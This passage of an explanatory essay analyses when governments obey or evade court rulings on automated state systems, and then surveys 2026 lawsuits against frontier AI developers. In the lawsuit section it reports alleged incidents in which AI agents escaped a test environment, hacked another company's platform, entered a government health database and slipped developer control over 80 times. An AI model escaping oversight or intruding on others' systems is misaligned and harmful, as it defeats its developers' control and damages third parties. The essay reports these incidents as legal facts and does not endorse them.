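where b is what it gains by evading instead of complying, p is the chance that enough voters notice the evasion and are convinced of it, and c is the political cost if they do. The cost depends largely on how much the public supports the court. Vanberg's *Transparency and Judicial Deference* (2004), a chapter of the same book, calls the chance of being noticed "transparency" and expects it to be higher in cases that attract public attention.

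The numbers in this table are invented, on an arbitrary scale of political value.

| Situation | b | p | c | p × c | The government |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity card that every adult must carry | 20 | 0.6 | 100 | 60 | Complies |
| Secret fraud score for benefit claimants | 20 | 0.05 | 100 | 5 | Evades |
| The same score, with a published yearly audit | 20 | 0.3 | 100 | 30 | Complies |
| The identity card, if most voters dislike the ruling | 20 | 0.6 | 10 | 6 | Evades |

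The card and the score are worth the same to the government, and voters would be equally angry about either. The government obeys the ruling on the card but not the one on the score only because people can see the card. With these figures, it obeys once the chance that voters discover disobedience passes 0.2. Tripling voters' anger about the secret score would raise the expected penalty only to 15, which is still too low to make the government obey, while the audit raises it to 30.

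The last row resembles a 1995 German case in which the constitutional court ruled against a Bavarian requirement for a crucifix in every public elementary school classroom. The ruling drew wide public attention. More than 30,000 people demonstrated against it in Munich, and over 700,000 signed a petition. Bavaria then passed a law that still required the crosses, with a vague procedure for parents who objected.

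Press coverage gives a rough idea of how likely voters are to notice. Engst, Grundmanns and Gschwend (2021), in *Give them the word, they sharpen the sword*, examined 202 decisions by the German court's full panels from 2009 to 2017. Newspapers reported 73 of them within 100 days. Of the 31 decisions issued without a press release, they reported two. If about two-thirds of such a prominent court's rulings go unreported, a change to a scoring program three years after a ruling will probably attract even less notice, unless a campaign group or journalist looks for it.

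The model predicts whether a government will obey a ruling, not whether the system will end. When judges object only to missing rules, the government gives up little by obeying, so it complies and keeps its software. British police did this after the Welsh facial recognition case. Governments are tempted to evade a ruling mainly when it would take away something they want.

### How judges respond to the risk

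Judges can anticipate evasion too, and an openly ignored ruling damages their authority. According to *Pushing boundaries*, Vanberg found that Germany's constitutional court holds back when the public is unlikely to notice evasion. The main finding of Vanberg's book is that the governing majority's interests, public opinion and the visibility of the issue all influence what the judges decide. Researchers in this field treat oral hearings and briefs from outside groups as signs that a case has a larger audience. Krehbiel's study of the German court, *Elections, public awareness, and the efficacy of constitutional review* (2019), adds that a nearby national election makes people more attentive and so favours bolder rulings.

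These results fit the model, but they concern judges, not governments. They also make it harder to interpret counts of how often legislatures comply, since legislatures may seldom defy courts because courts seldom provoke them. Hall and Ura's finding that the US Supreme Court is less likely to strike down an important law that current lawmakers support is evidence for this. *Efficacious judging on apex courts* gives two explanations for why such conflict may be rare. Judges may share the views of the politicians in power, or they may foresee an attack and avoid it. Neither explanation would mean that a government obeys rulings it hates. If judges are also more cautious about programs nobody can see, the most secret automated systems may be underrepresented among the rulings.

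Judges can also choose how clearly to write. Jeffrey Staton and Vanberg argued in 2008 that a specific order puts pressure on the government by making evasion easier to spot. But if the government would defy the order anyway, a vague one hides the defiance and spares the court some embarrassment. Sternberg (2019) tested this argument in *No Public, No Power*, using word lists and machine learning to measure vague language in decisions of the German court and the less popular French Constitutional Council. He concluded that courts adapt their wording to the risk of defiance, and that how they do so depends on their public support. The German police data ruling of 2023 set out a detailed scale of conditions, which suggests that the court expected legislatures to comply.

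Clear orders seem to improve compliance. Stiansen found that European states comply sooner with specific judgments and tend to do nothing at first after vague ones. Hughey and colleagues report that the effect holds even after allowing for how accountable each government is, and think it is strongest where the public supports the court. But judges may find it easiest to be specific when the remedy is simple, and states would carry out simple remedies sooner anyway.

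### Whether voters punish defiance

Driscoll and colleagues ran survey experiments in the United States, Germany, Hungary and Poland during the Covid-19 pandemic, when governments everywhere were imposing similar restrictions. In one experiment, respondents read about a lockdown that the government went ahead with. The researchers varied at random whether a court had approved it or ruled against it.

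In the United States and Germany, people accepted the policy less if the government had ignored a ruling. In Hungary and Poland, where governments had brought the courts under their influence, a ruling made little difference. This drop in acceptance depended on both a court that people saw as independent and citizens who valued the rule of law. Sternberg's account of Hungary suggests how far a government can go where these conditions are missing. The government there has taken laws that the court struck down and written them into the constitution.

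The penalty was modest even in the favourable countries. Nelson told the Niskanen Center, an American think tank, that the effect was not enormous and appeared only among certain people. A president's opponents already dislike the policy, so a court defeat can lose the president votes only among supporters. For a fraud score or a police watchlist, c is therefore the number of the government's own voters who would mind, and many of them may feel the program is aimed at someone else.

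In *Public Reactions to Noncompliance with Judicial Orders* (2021), Carlin and colleagues tracked how often officials in Colombia failed to carry out the *tutela*, an order that a judge can issue to protect someone's rights, and gave this figure to people in three online survey experiments. Respondents found the rate highly unacceptable, whatever excuses the researchers offered for the officials, though their reactions depended on what they had expected. This is encouraging for courts that publish such data, because one worry is that publishing it will lead people to regard disobedience as normal. Costa Rica's Supreme Court has published such data through a system for monitoring compliance with its orders, which Gauri, Staton and Vargas Cullell studied in 2015.

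On the other hand, *Executives Strike Back*, an American survey experiment, found that people were more likely to vote for a candidate who ignored a Supreme Court decision that had harmed their own party. Driscoll and colleagues found that party loyalty did not cancel the effect they found. Both results may be right, because telling respondents that a ruling hurt their party gives them a reason to resent the court. Rulings on software are seldom partisan in this way, although one on welfare fraud or immigration files could become so.

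Publicity can even harm a court that lacks strong public support. Krehbiel (2020), in *Public Awareness and the Behavior of Unpopular Courts*, argues that an attentive public gives a government an electoral reason to defy such a court, even if other institutions may punish the government for it. His analysis of rulings by the EU Court of Justice supports this argument, which may help explain why European governments have resisted the data retention rulings so openly for so long.

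### What popularity and federalism add

Kelly applies similar reasoning to Canada, where he thinks scholars have too readily assumed that a Charter victory changes policy. He counts 101 Supreme Court decisions between 1982 and 2022 that struck down or corrected a law or an official's use of discretion. The court made the correction itself in 24 of them, for example by narrowing the wording, and left the response to the government in the other 77.

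In Kelly's view, what happened after a ruling depended on whether it was popular with the governments and others who had to carry it out, and on how many of them there were. After the court protected a supervised drug-injection site in Vancouver in 2011, Stephen Harper's government passed an Act that made new sites much harder to open. Kelly calls this outflanking the court. He and Matthew Hennigar use the term "notwithstanding-by-stealth" for reversing a ruling by ordinary statute without using the override clause. The number of parties matters for assisted dying, for example, because Parliament writes the criminal law but provinces and doctors provide the service.

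The British fingerprint databases show the same effect, since one parliament could provide the remedy for England and Wales, while Northern Ireland needed several bodies to act. A remedy for software run jointly by police, tax and welfare agencies, like that of the Dutch partnerships, would also need several bodies to act.

### The sceptics

Gerald Rosenberg argues in *The Hollow Hope* that American courts rarely bring about social change without help from politicians. His central example is school segregation. A decade after the Supreme Court ruled against it in 1954, only about 1% of black children in the South went to school with white children. Schools desegregated rapidly after Congress passed the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and federal school funding began to depend on compliance.

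Dixon (2024), in *Dynamic, Regressive, or Obstructionist Courts*, a review of the 2023 edition of Rosenberg's book, notes a newer worry among American progressives that the Supreme Court may block or reverse the change they want. This partly answers Rosenberg, because a court too weak to bring about a change may still be able to block one. Claimants against automated systems usually want the state to stop doing something, so his evidence counts less against them. The Idaho case illustrates both points.

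Adam Chilton and Mila Versteeg's *How Constitutional Rights Matter* (2020) is about written rights in general. It compares the rights in constitutions around the world with how governments behave, and finds that rights people exercise alone, such as free expression or freedom from torture, made little difference on average. Rights exercised through organisations, such as unions, parties and churches, made more difference, because an organisation can notice a breach and fight back.

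Privacy looks like one of the weaker rights, and people on a secret list cannot organise because they don't know they are on it. But the study measures the effect of putting a right into a constitution, not of winning a case. By the time a case is won, someone has usually organised, as in the lawsuits over SyRI and German police software. The study's theory therefore explains rather well which systems end up in court.

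### Should judges defer to a considered reply?

If the legislature answers a ruling with a new law, the court may have to review that law too. How strictly the court reviews it affects how much the legislature will concede.

Dixon (2009) argues in *The Supreme Court of Canada, Charter Dialogue, and Deference* that a court's first ruling should bind the legislature, and that judges may reason as broadly as they need to in order to draw attention to a neglected right. If the legislature then passes a considered reply, judges should uphold it as long as it is reasonable, narrowing what they said earlier if necessary. Her main argument is democratic, because Charter rights are worded so openly that reasonable people disagree about them, and by the second case the judges know what the legislature thinks about the exact question. She thinks the override clause is used too rarely to give legislatures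 this chance to respond, which was truer in 2009 than it is now.

Kelly's view supports hers. He thinks that whether a limit on a right is justified is largely a question of policy, and he does not see why judges should always have the final say on it.

Roach, who trusts legislatures less, wants judges to lean neither way. He also objects to how the Supreme Court of Canada upheld the new law on sexual assault records in *Mills*. The court tried to reconcile the competing rights without making the government justify the limit, which risks shifting the burden to the accused. The court has had no settled approach. In 2002 it struck down the second ban on prisoners' voting but upheld part of a reply law in another case, and in 2004 it was deferential in a third.

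Deference makes most sense if the legislature has learned something the judges did not know. For a police database, that might be an independent test of error rates, or figures showing how many cases a narrower search would miss. Germany's bill on storing IP addresses offers little evidence of this kind. In Vanberg's model, deference also gives a government less reason to concede much, because it expects a lenient second review. But strictness has a drawback too. Belgium is on its third data retention law, and each round has taken years while companies went on storing data.

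A government that wins when a court reviews its system a second time may also gain politically. In survey experiments, Sternberg found that a court's approval can increase support for a policy if people regard the court as legitimate. However, Driscoll and colleagues found that a ruling in the government's favour did not change people's views.

### Conditions under which a ruling holds

The model and its tests suggest seven conditions that should help a ruling against an automated state system last. Each condition fits some of the case histories but not others.

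| Condition | Why it should help | A case that fits | A case that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges object to the measure itself, not to missing rules | Better drafting cannot save it | Portugal gave up general storage of traffic and location data | SyRI ended although new safeguards might have saved it |
| The remedy has a deadline | Doing nothing stops being free | Poland's profiling power lapsed after 12 months | Idaho missed its deadline for a new tool |
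| People can see the system | Evasion is easier to notice | Jamaica made identity enrolment voluntary | Facial recognition spread on British streets |
| Organised groups sue repeatedly | Somebody checks the reply | The British immigration exemption gained real safeguards after a second challenge | Arkansas replaced one care algorithm with another |
| An independent body monitors compliance | Officials must report what they did | England and Wales cleared their DNA databases | Northern Ireland, under the same supervision, did not |
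| The state may owe damages | Continuing gets more expensive | Robodebt's class action helped to win refunds | Congress gave American phone companies immunity |
| Little money has gone into the system | Nobody has to replace anything | Hamburg lost a police power it had never used | Robodebt stopped after four years in operation |

A deadline helps only if the government loses something by missing it. In 2014 the German court gave parliament time to rewrite the inheritance tax on family businesses. According to Sternberg, parliament missed the deadline and acted only after a senior judge wrote that the court would take up the matter again. The Polish profiling power, by contrast, would have lapsed automatically at the deadline. Idaho's missed deadline did the claimants less harm than it might have because their old budgets continued.

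The government cannot recover money it has already spent, so strictly that money should not affect its decision. A working system matters because obeying may mean paying for a replacement and doing without the system's results in the meantime, which raises b. The condition may also work partly through the court, since judges can be more lenient with a system already in use, as they were in Hesse.

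The list is tentative because it comes partly from the same cases that the table uses to test it. There are also too few cases to separate the effects of seven conditions, several of which tend to occur together. Organised claimants, for instance, are often the people who make a system visible and ask for damages. A fair test would need a set of rulings, including obscure ones, chosen before anyone knew how they turned out.

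Some cases do not fit the model, which is about voters. British governments have changed the law after most of the declarations of incompatibility that survived appeal, even when this helped unpopular groups such as foreign terrorism suspects. Few voters would have punished ministers for doing nothing. Ministers may have wanted to avoid a later defeat at the European Court of Human Rights, or may have been used to following legal advice. Driscoll and colleagues discuss such penalties and habits among politicians alongside the model.

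SyRI is odd in a different way, because the Dutch government gave up a system it could have tried to repair. But if officials quietly kept using a version of it, the case fits the model, since they complied in public and evaded the ruling where p was low.

Kenya is the hardest case to explain. Its government skipped the risk assessment a second time, although the new identity scheme was highly visible and campaigners were certain to sue. By Vanberg's reasoning, it should have complied readily. Carelessness explains this better than calculation does, though ministers may have guessed correctly that a second suspension would be short.

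## Lawsuits over frontier AI

A government that loses a case over its own software has to decide whether to obey, but the main lawsuits over *frontier AI* (the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) are against the companies that build it. As of late 2026, several plaintiffs are asking American judges to slow or stop the development of these models. They rely mostly on ordinary state law, so a legislature could reverse a ruling without overriding anyone's constitutional rights.

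### The suit of 12 November 2026

Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court, a state trial court. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they allege that in July hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and hacked another company's platform, and that OpenAI found out only days later. They describe other incidents, including one in which an agent got into an Australian government health database. They also rely heavily on the companies' own warnings, such as Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's estimate that there is about a 25% chance the future of AI goes "really, really badly".

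California's Unfair Competition Law bans any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practice. A business that breaks some other law can thereby break this one as well. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the plaintiffs call five practices unlawful:

- letting AI systems improve themselves;
- developing AI that matches or exceeds human intelligence;
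- deploying advanced systems that pose catastrophic risks;
- deploying systems that hack other people's computers;
- deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

They also argue that the companies have created a public nuisance, which roughly means harm to the public's health or to its use of property.

*Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. The law lets private plaintiffs ask for such an order, or for their own money back, but not for damages. No company had filed a response by 13 November, and no judge seems to have ruled by early December.

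The companies will probably first argue that these plaintiffs have no right to sue. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have been able to sue under this law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that argument from a doctors' association, provided that the organisation used the resources to protect an existing mission and not to prepare its lawsuit. Federal courts have been stricter since a 2024 US Supreme Court ruling, which may be one reason the nonprofits chose a state court.

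The companies can also attack the nuisance claim. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, refusing to extend nuisance law to a lawful product. California's judges have been more receptive to such claims. In 2017 an appeal court there held paint makers liable for promoting lead paint for use in homes when they knew it was dangerous.

The defence most likely to appeal to a cautious judge is that the legislature should decide. California judges may decline a case under this law if it would draw them into complex economic policy. In 2025 the state passed an Act that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the companies can argue that the Act regulates their work without banning it. The defence is incomplete because the legislature's failure to ban something does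 not make it lawful.

### The states' narrower demands

Four days later California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI alone, under the same law and the law of public nuisance. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI has told Bonta's office that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public of strict controls and constant oversight that it did not provide. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI replies that he is singling it out over a problem that every major lab has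 identified, and that it has strengthened its safeguards.

Florida sued OpenAI in June under its consumer protection statute and for nuisance, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*. In September it asked for an order against new models without outside guardrails (Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models*). That request was still pending in mid-November, according to Tuoi Tre News' *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic hit with lawsuit seeking halt to frontier AI development* (2026), which also mentions suits by eight other states.

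| Plaintiff | Sued | Main order sought |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | OpenAI and its chief executive | No new models without third-party guardrails; no ChatGPT for minors |
| Eight states | OpenAI | Penalties; no self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they follow human values |
| Four nonprofits | Five companies | No further development of the most advanced models |
| California | OpenAI | Safer practices, penalties, surrender of profits |

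The nonprofits' suit differs from California's much as a proportionality ruling differs from a legality ruling. If Bonta wins, OpenAI can go on training once it builds more secure test environments and monitors them properly, but better safeguards alone will not satisfy the order the nonprofits want. A judge who is unsure how dangerous the models are will find it much easier to order safeguards than to grant what the nonprofits want.

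### Why ordinary state law is easy to change

If a California judge granted the freeze in 2027, the companies would appeal. The order would probably bind them in the meantime, because an appeal in California does not automatically suspend an order that forbids something. The companies could also ask lawmakers for help.

The state legislature could exempt AI development from the Unfair Competition Law with an ordinary statute. Voters already narrowed the law in 2004 through Proposition 64, which introduced the rule about lost money or property after complaints that lawyers were using the law to pressure small businesses into settlements. The California Supreme Court applied the new rule to pending suits.

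Congress could go further, because federal law prevails over state law, including a state's constitution. If it barred states from restricting AI development, the freeze would lose its legal basis even if the judgment was final. The rule in *Plaut*, that Congress can't reopen finished cases, protects an award of money much better than an order about future conduct, which is all the nonprofits have asked for. In the 1850s the Supreme Court ruled that a bridge at Wheeling unlawfully obstructed the Ohio River. Congress then declared the bridge lawful, and in 1856 the court accepted that it could stay.

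A statute could not undo a ruling on a federal constitutional right. If the Supreme Court held that running a frontier model over everyone's phone records was an unreasonable search by police, neither Congress nor a state could authorise it by statute. But the US Constitution mostly restrains governments, so nobody can bring such a claim against a company for training a model. Plaintiffs use consumer and nuisance law because little else applies to private developers.

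### Stratton Oakmont and Section 230

American lawmakers have answered lawsuits against an industry before. In October 1994 an anonymous user of Prodigy, an early online service, accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud on a message board. The firm sued Prodigy for $200 million. In May 1995 a New York trial judge held Prodigy responsible for the post, as a newspaper would be, because it told customers that it controlled its boards and used software and volunteers to remove offensive messages. Four years earlier a federal judge had ruled that a rival, CompuServe, was not liable for its users' posts, which it did not check. Together, the two rulings gave online services a legal reason not to check what users posted.

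Representatives Christopher Cox and Ron Wyden wrote an amendment to change this. It became law as Section 230 in February 1996, less than nine months after the ruling, although Prodigy and the brokerage had already settled. Under it, no one may treat an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, and the service keeps this protection when it removes offensive material. Congress had meant to protect companies that moderated, but in 1997 a federal appeals court extended the protection to services that leave a post up after learning that it is false.

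Under Section 230, plaintiffs can still sue the person who wrote a post, and they can sue the service over content it helped create. The section does not affect federal criminal law or intellectual property law, and in 2018 Congress removed services' protection against some sex-trafficking claims. The two legislators who wrote it have both said that it does not cover text a chatbot generates. That is the natural reading, but the courts have not settled the question. Section 230 would be even harder to apply to an AI agent that breaks into a server, because the developer is not publishing anyone's information.

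### The gun makers' shield

Starting in October 1998, New Orleans, Chicago and about 30 other cities and counties sued gun makers. They argued that the guns lacked safety devices and that careless distribution was a public nuisance because it supplied criminals. Many of the suits failed. Smith & Wesson agreed in 2000 to change its designs and sales rules, and gun owners boycotted it. Louisiana passed a law in 1999 that ended New Orleans's case, and most other states eventually passed similar laws protecting gun makers.

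In October 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act. It bars most suits against gun makers and sellers over crimes that other people commit with guns, and it required courts to dismiss pending suits immediately. The gun makers had mostly been winning in court before the act passed, whereas the telephone companies got their immunity in 2008 after losing an important ruling.

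The Act has six exceptions. For example, victims can still sue over a defective gun that injures someone in normal use, or over a sale to a buyer the dealer should have known was dangerous. Most later disputes have been about the exception for suits against companies that knowingly break a statute "applicable to" the sale or marketing of guns. In 2008 a federal appeals court held that New York's general nuisance statute did not qualify. In 2019 Connecticut's highest court held that the state's unfair trade practices law did, so families of people killed at Sandy Hook school could sue Remington over its advertising. Remington's insurers paid $73 million in 2022. Several states have since written statutes specifically about guns to fit this exception. The US Supreme Court read the exception narrowly in June 2025, when it unanimously rejected Mexico's suit against American gun makers.

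Connecticut's statute is the same kind of law the nonprofits are using in California. If Congress copied the 2005 Act for AI, the nonprofits' suit might depend on a few words about which state statutes people could still sue under. Such a law would do little to protect OpenAI over the July hack, because it shields companies from liability for what other people do with their products, and the plaintiffs say OpenAI's own agents attacked Hugging Face during the company's tests.

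### Pre-emption and liability shields in late 2026

Under federal *pre-emption*, Congress blocks or replaces state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI laws from a budget bill. Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025) reports that Republicans tried again that November. In December President Donald Trump signed an order against state AI regulation. The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025) calls California the hardest hit because it has passed more AI rules than any other state since 2016. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order relies on federal lawsuits and pressure through grants.

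A more serious attempt came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft that would block state laws on AI development for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). In exchange, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind would undergo audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, and a safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

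The nonprofits want to stop AI development. Whether a law like this would end their suit depends on whether it covers any state law that a court applies to AI or only state laws written about AI. The Unfair Competition Law is a general statute that also covers, for example, misleading gym contracts.

Lawmakers have also proposed protecting AI developers from liability directly. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act of 2025 would protect developers from some claims when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their models, if the developers publish enough about how the models work. In 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill that would protect developers from liability even for a disaster, if they had published safety reports and had not caused it intentionally or recklessly. Neither bill seems to have become law.

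No legislature appears to have passed a law in response to a ruling against a frontier developer, and courts have made few such rulings. Dozens of AI bills were before Congress in September (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). Democrats will control both chambers from January. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the patchwork of state laws to continue but thinks a federal standard is possible. Such a standard could help plaintiffs by setting duties that companies might breach, or it could replace state claims altogether.

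### When the government is the customer

The most important rulings on government purchases of frontier models come from a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the department in July 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the company's terms prohibited using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". In February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded a term allowing all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. In March he declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

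The department had relied on two legal powers, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In March, a federal judge in San Francisco blocked one designation, finding that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. The judge ruled that designation unlawful in August. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that keeping Claude in its systems posed a national security risk. According to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026), the ruling supports restrictions on the military and on contractors' Pentagon work, and Anthropic was considering a further appeal.

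Anthropic's win in San Francisco therefore did not restore Claude to the Pentagon. Dutch officials could likewise still point to another section of the same Act after a court ruled against SyRI. CCIA, an industry association, objects in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the appeals court has widened what counts as a supply chain risk and made contractors less certain of their position. The ruling also matters to people the state might watch, because a supplier's contract is one of the few limits on an automated state system that doesn't require the people affected to sue, and suppliers may now hesitate to insist on such limits.

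A second case concerned how officials used a model. In 2025 staff of the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team, gave ChatGPT descriptions of humanities grants and asked whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion. The government then cancelled more than 1,400 grants. In May 2026 a federal judge in New York ruled the cancellations unlawful, mainly because officials had discriminated against certain viewpoints and the team had no authority over the grants. The cancellations would have been unlawful even if staff had read every description themselves, so the ruling does little to restrict the use of chatbots for sorting files.

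### How a company differs from a ministry

When a ministry loses in court, its own government can draft a law to undo the ruling. A company that loses has to lobby for such a law, and a judge can fine it for contempt if it ignores the order in the meantime. But outsiders may find it harder to check whether a company has complied. California Attorney General Rob Bonta complains that OpenAI answered his subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages.

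Frontier models also change faster than welfare software. The Sandy Hook families sued in December 2014 and settled in February 2022, while AI developers replace their leading models several times a year. An order about a named model would be out of date before any appeal ended. An order about conduct, such as one that let OpenAI test agents with hacking skills only on computers cut off from the internet, would cover each new model. The nonprofits frame their demand around conduct, but a judge would still have to decide repeatedly which models count as the most advanced.

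An AI developer can move some of its work to avoid a judgment, whereas Jamaica's government could not have moved its identity scheme abroad. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI have their headquarters in or near San Francisco, so a California judge can easily reach the people who decide what to train. Developers elsewhere, including Chinese companies that let anyone download their models, would be free to continue training. The companies can also argue that one state may not regulate research in Texas or Arizona. The Trump administration is reluctant to regulate partly because it fears losing to China, and an American freeze that left Chinese labs alone would strengthen the argument for federal pre-emption.

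Paying damages or settlements puts more pressure on companies than on most agencies. In July 2026 a federal judge gave final approval to a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors who accused it of pirating their books (Law360's *Anthropic's $1.5B Copyright Deal With Authors Gets Final OK*). But the judge who first heard the case had ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use. The settlement therefore made piracy expensive but did not restrict training on books. Damages also come after the harm, so they are poorly suited to the disasters that the nonprofits fear. The nonprofits point out that Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic incident.

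Finally, developers have constitutional rights, unlike ministries. Elon Musk's xAI is challenging a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. It argues that the data are trade secrets, which the state cannot take without compensation, according to the Institute for Law & AI. It also argues that the requirement violates its freedom of speech. A district court refused to block the law, and xAI has appealed, with groups such as the Open Markets Institute supporting the state. Other companies may argue that a model's output is speech. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that argument at an early stage of a suit over a teenager's suicide after conversations with a chatbot. If higher courts accepted it, developers would have a right that no legislature could remove, while the people suing them would still depend on statutes that legislatures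 can amend.

### Lawsuits as a brake

The best argument for suing is that Congress has not acted, and a court has to answer a properly filed claim. Lawsuits can also reveal facts. The public learned that OpenAI had lost control of its agents more than 80 times because an attorney general investigated. A suit may also change behaviour before any ruling, as some Canadian and German cases did. After Florida asked for its order, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had additional safeguards. The July hack had already given the company strong reasons to pause, so Florida's request can explain only part of the decision.

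Political deadlock could also help a ruling last, as it did for Canada's 1988 abortion ruling. Congress has failed for more than a year to agree on pre-emption, and the same disagreements would make it hard to pass a law shielding AI developers. The comparison with Canada is limited, because American lawmakers from both parties voted for all three earlier protections, for websites, gun makers and telephone companies. A freeze on some of the country's most valuable companies would also put far more pressure on Congress than any of those cases did.

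Opponents of the suits argue that a single trial judge should not set national policy on a technology that experts disagree about. That is a good objection to the freeze, which the judge would also have to supervise. In Idaho, ten years of court supervision have not produced a working budget tool. The objection is weaker against California's claims, since judges regularly decide whether a company misled the public or let a dangerous activity harm a neighbour.

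Suing can also backfire. After cities sued gun makers, the 2005 Act left them with less than they started with and blocked later claims by other victims. If a freeze on AI led to a law shielding AI companies from lawsuits, that law could similarly block claims by people whom a chatbot had harmed, even though they had never asked for the freeze. A separate suit alleges that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceX's AI division and Google broke antitrust law by agreeing to slow down, according to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*. If that claim succeeds, the companies will find it riskier to agree on a pause among themselves, and people who want a pause will depend even more on a court order or an Act of Congress.
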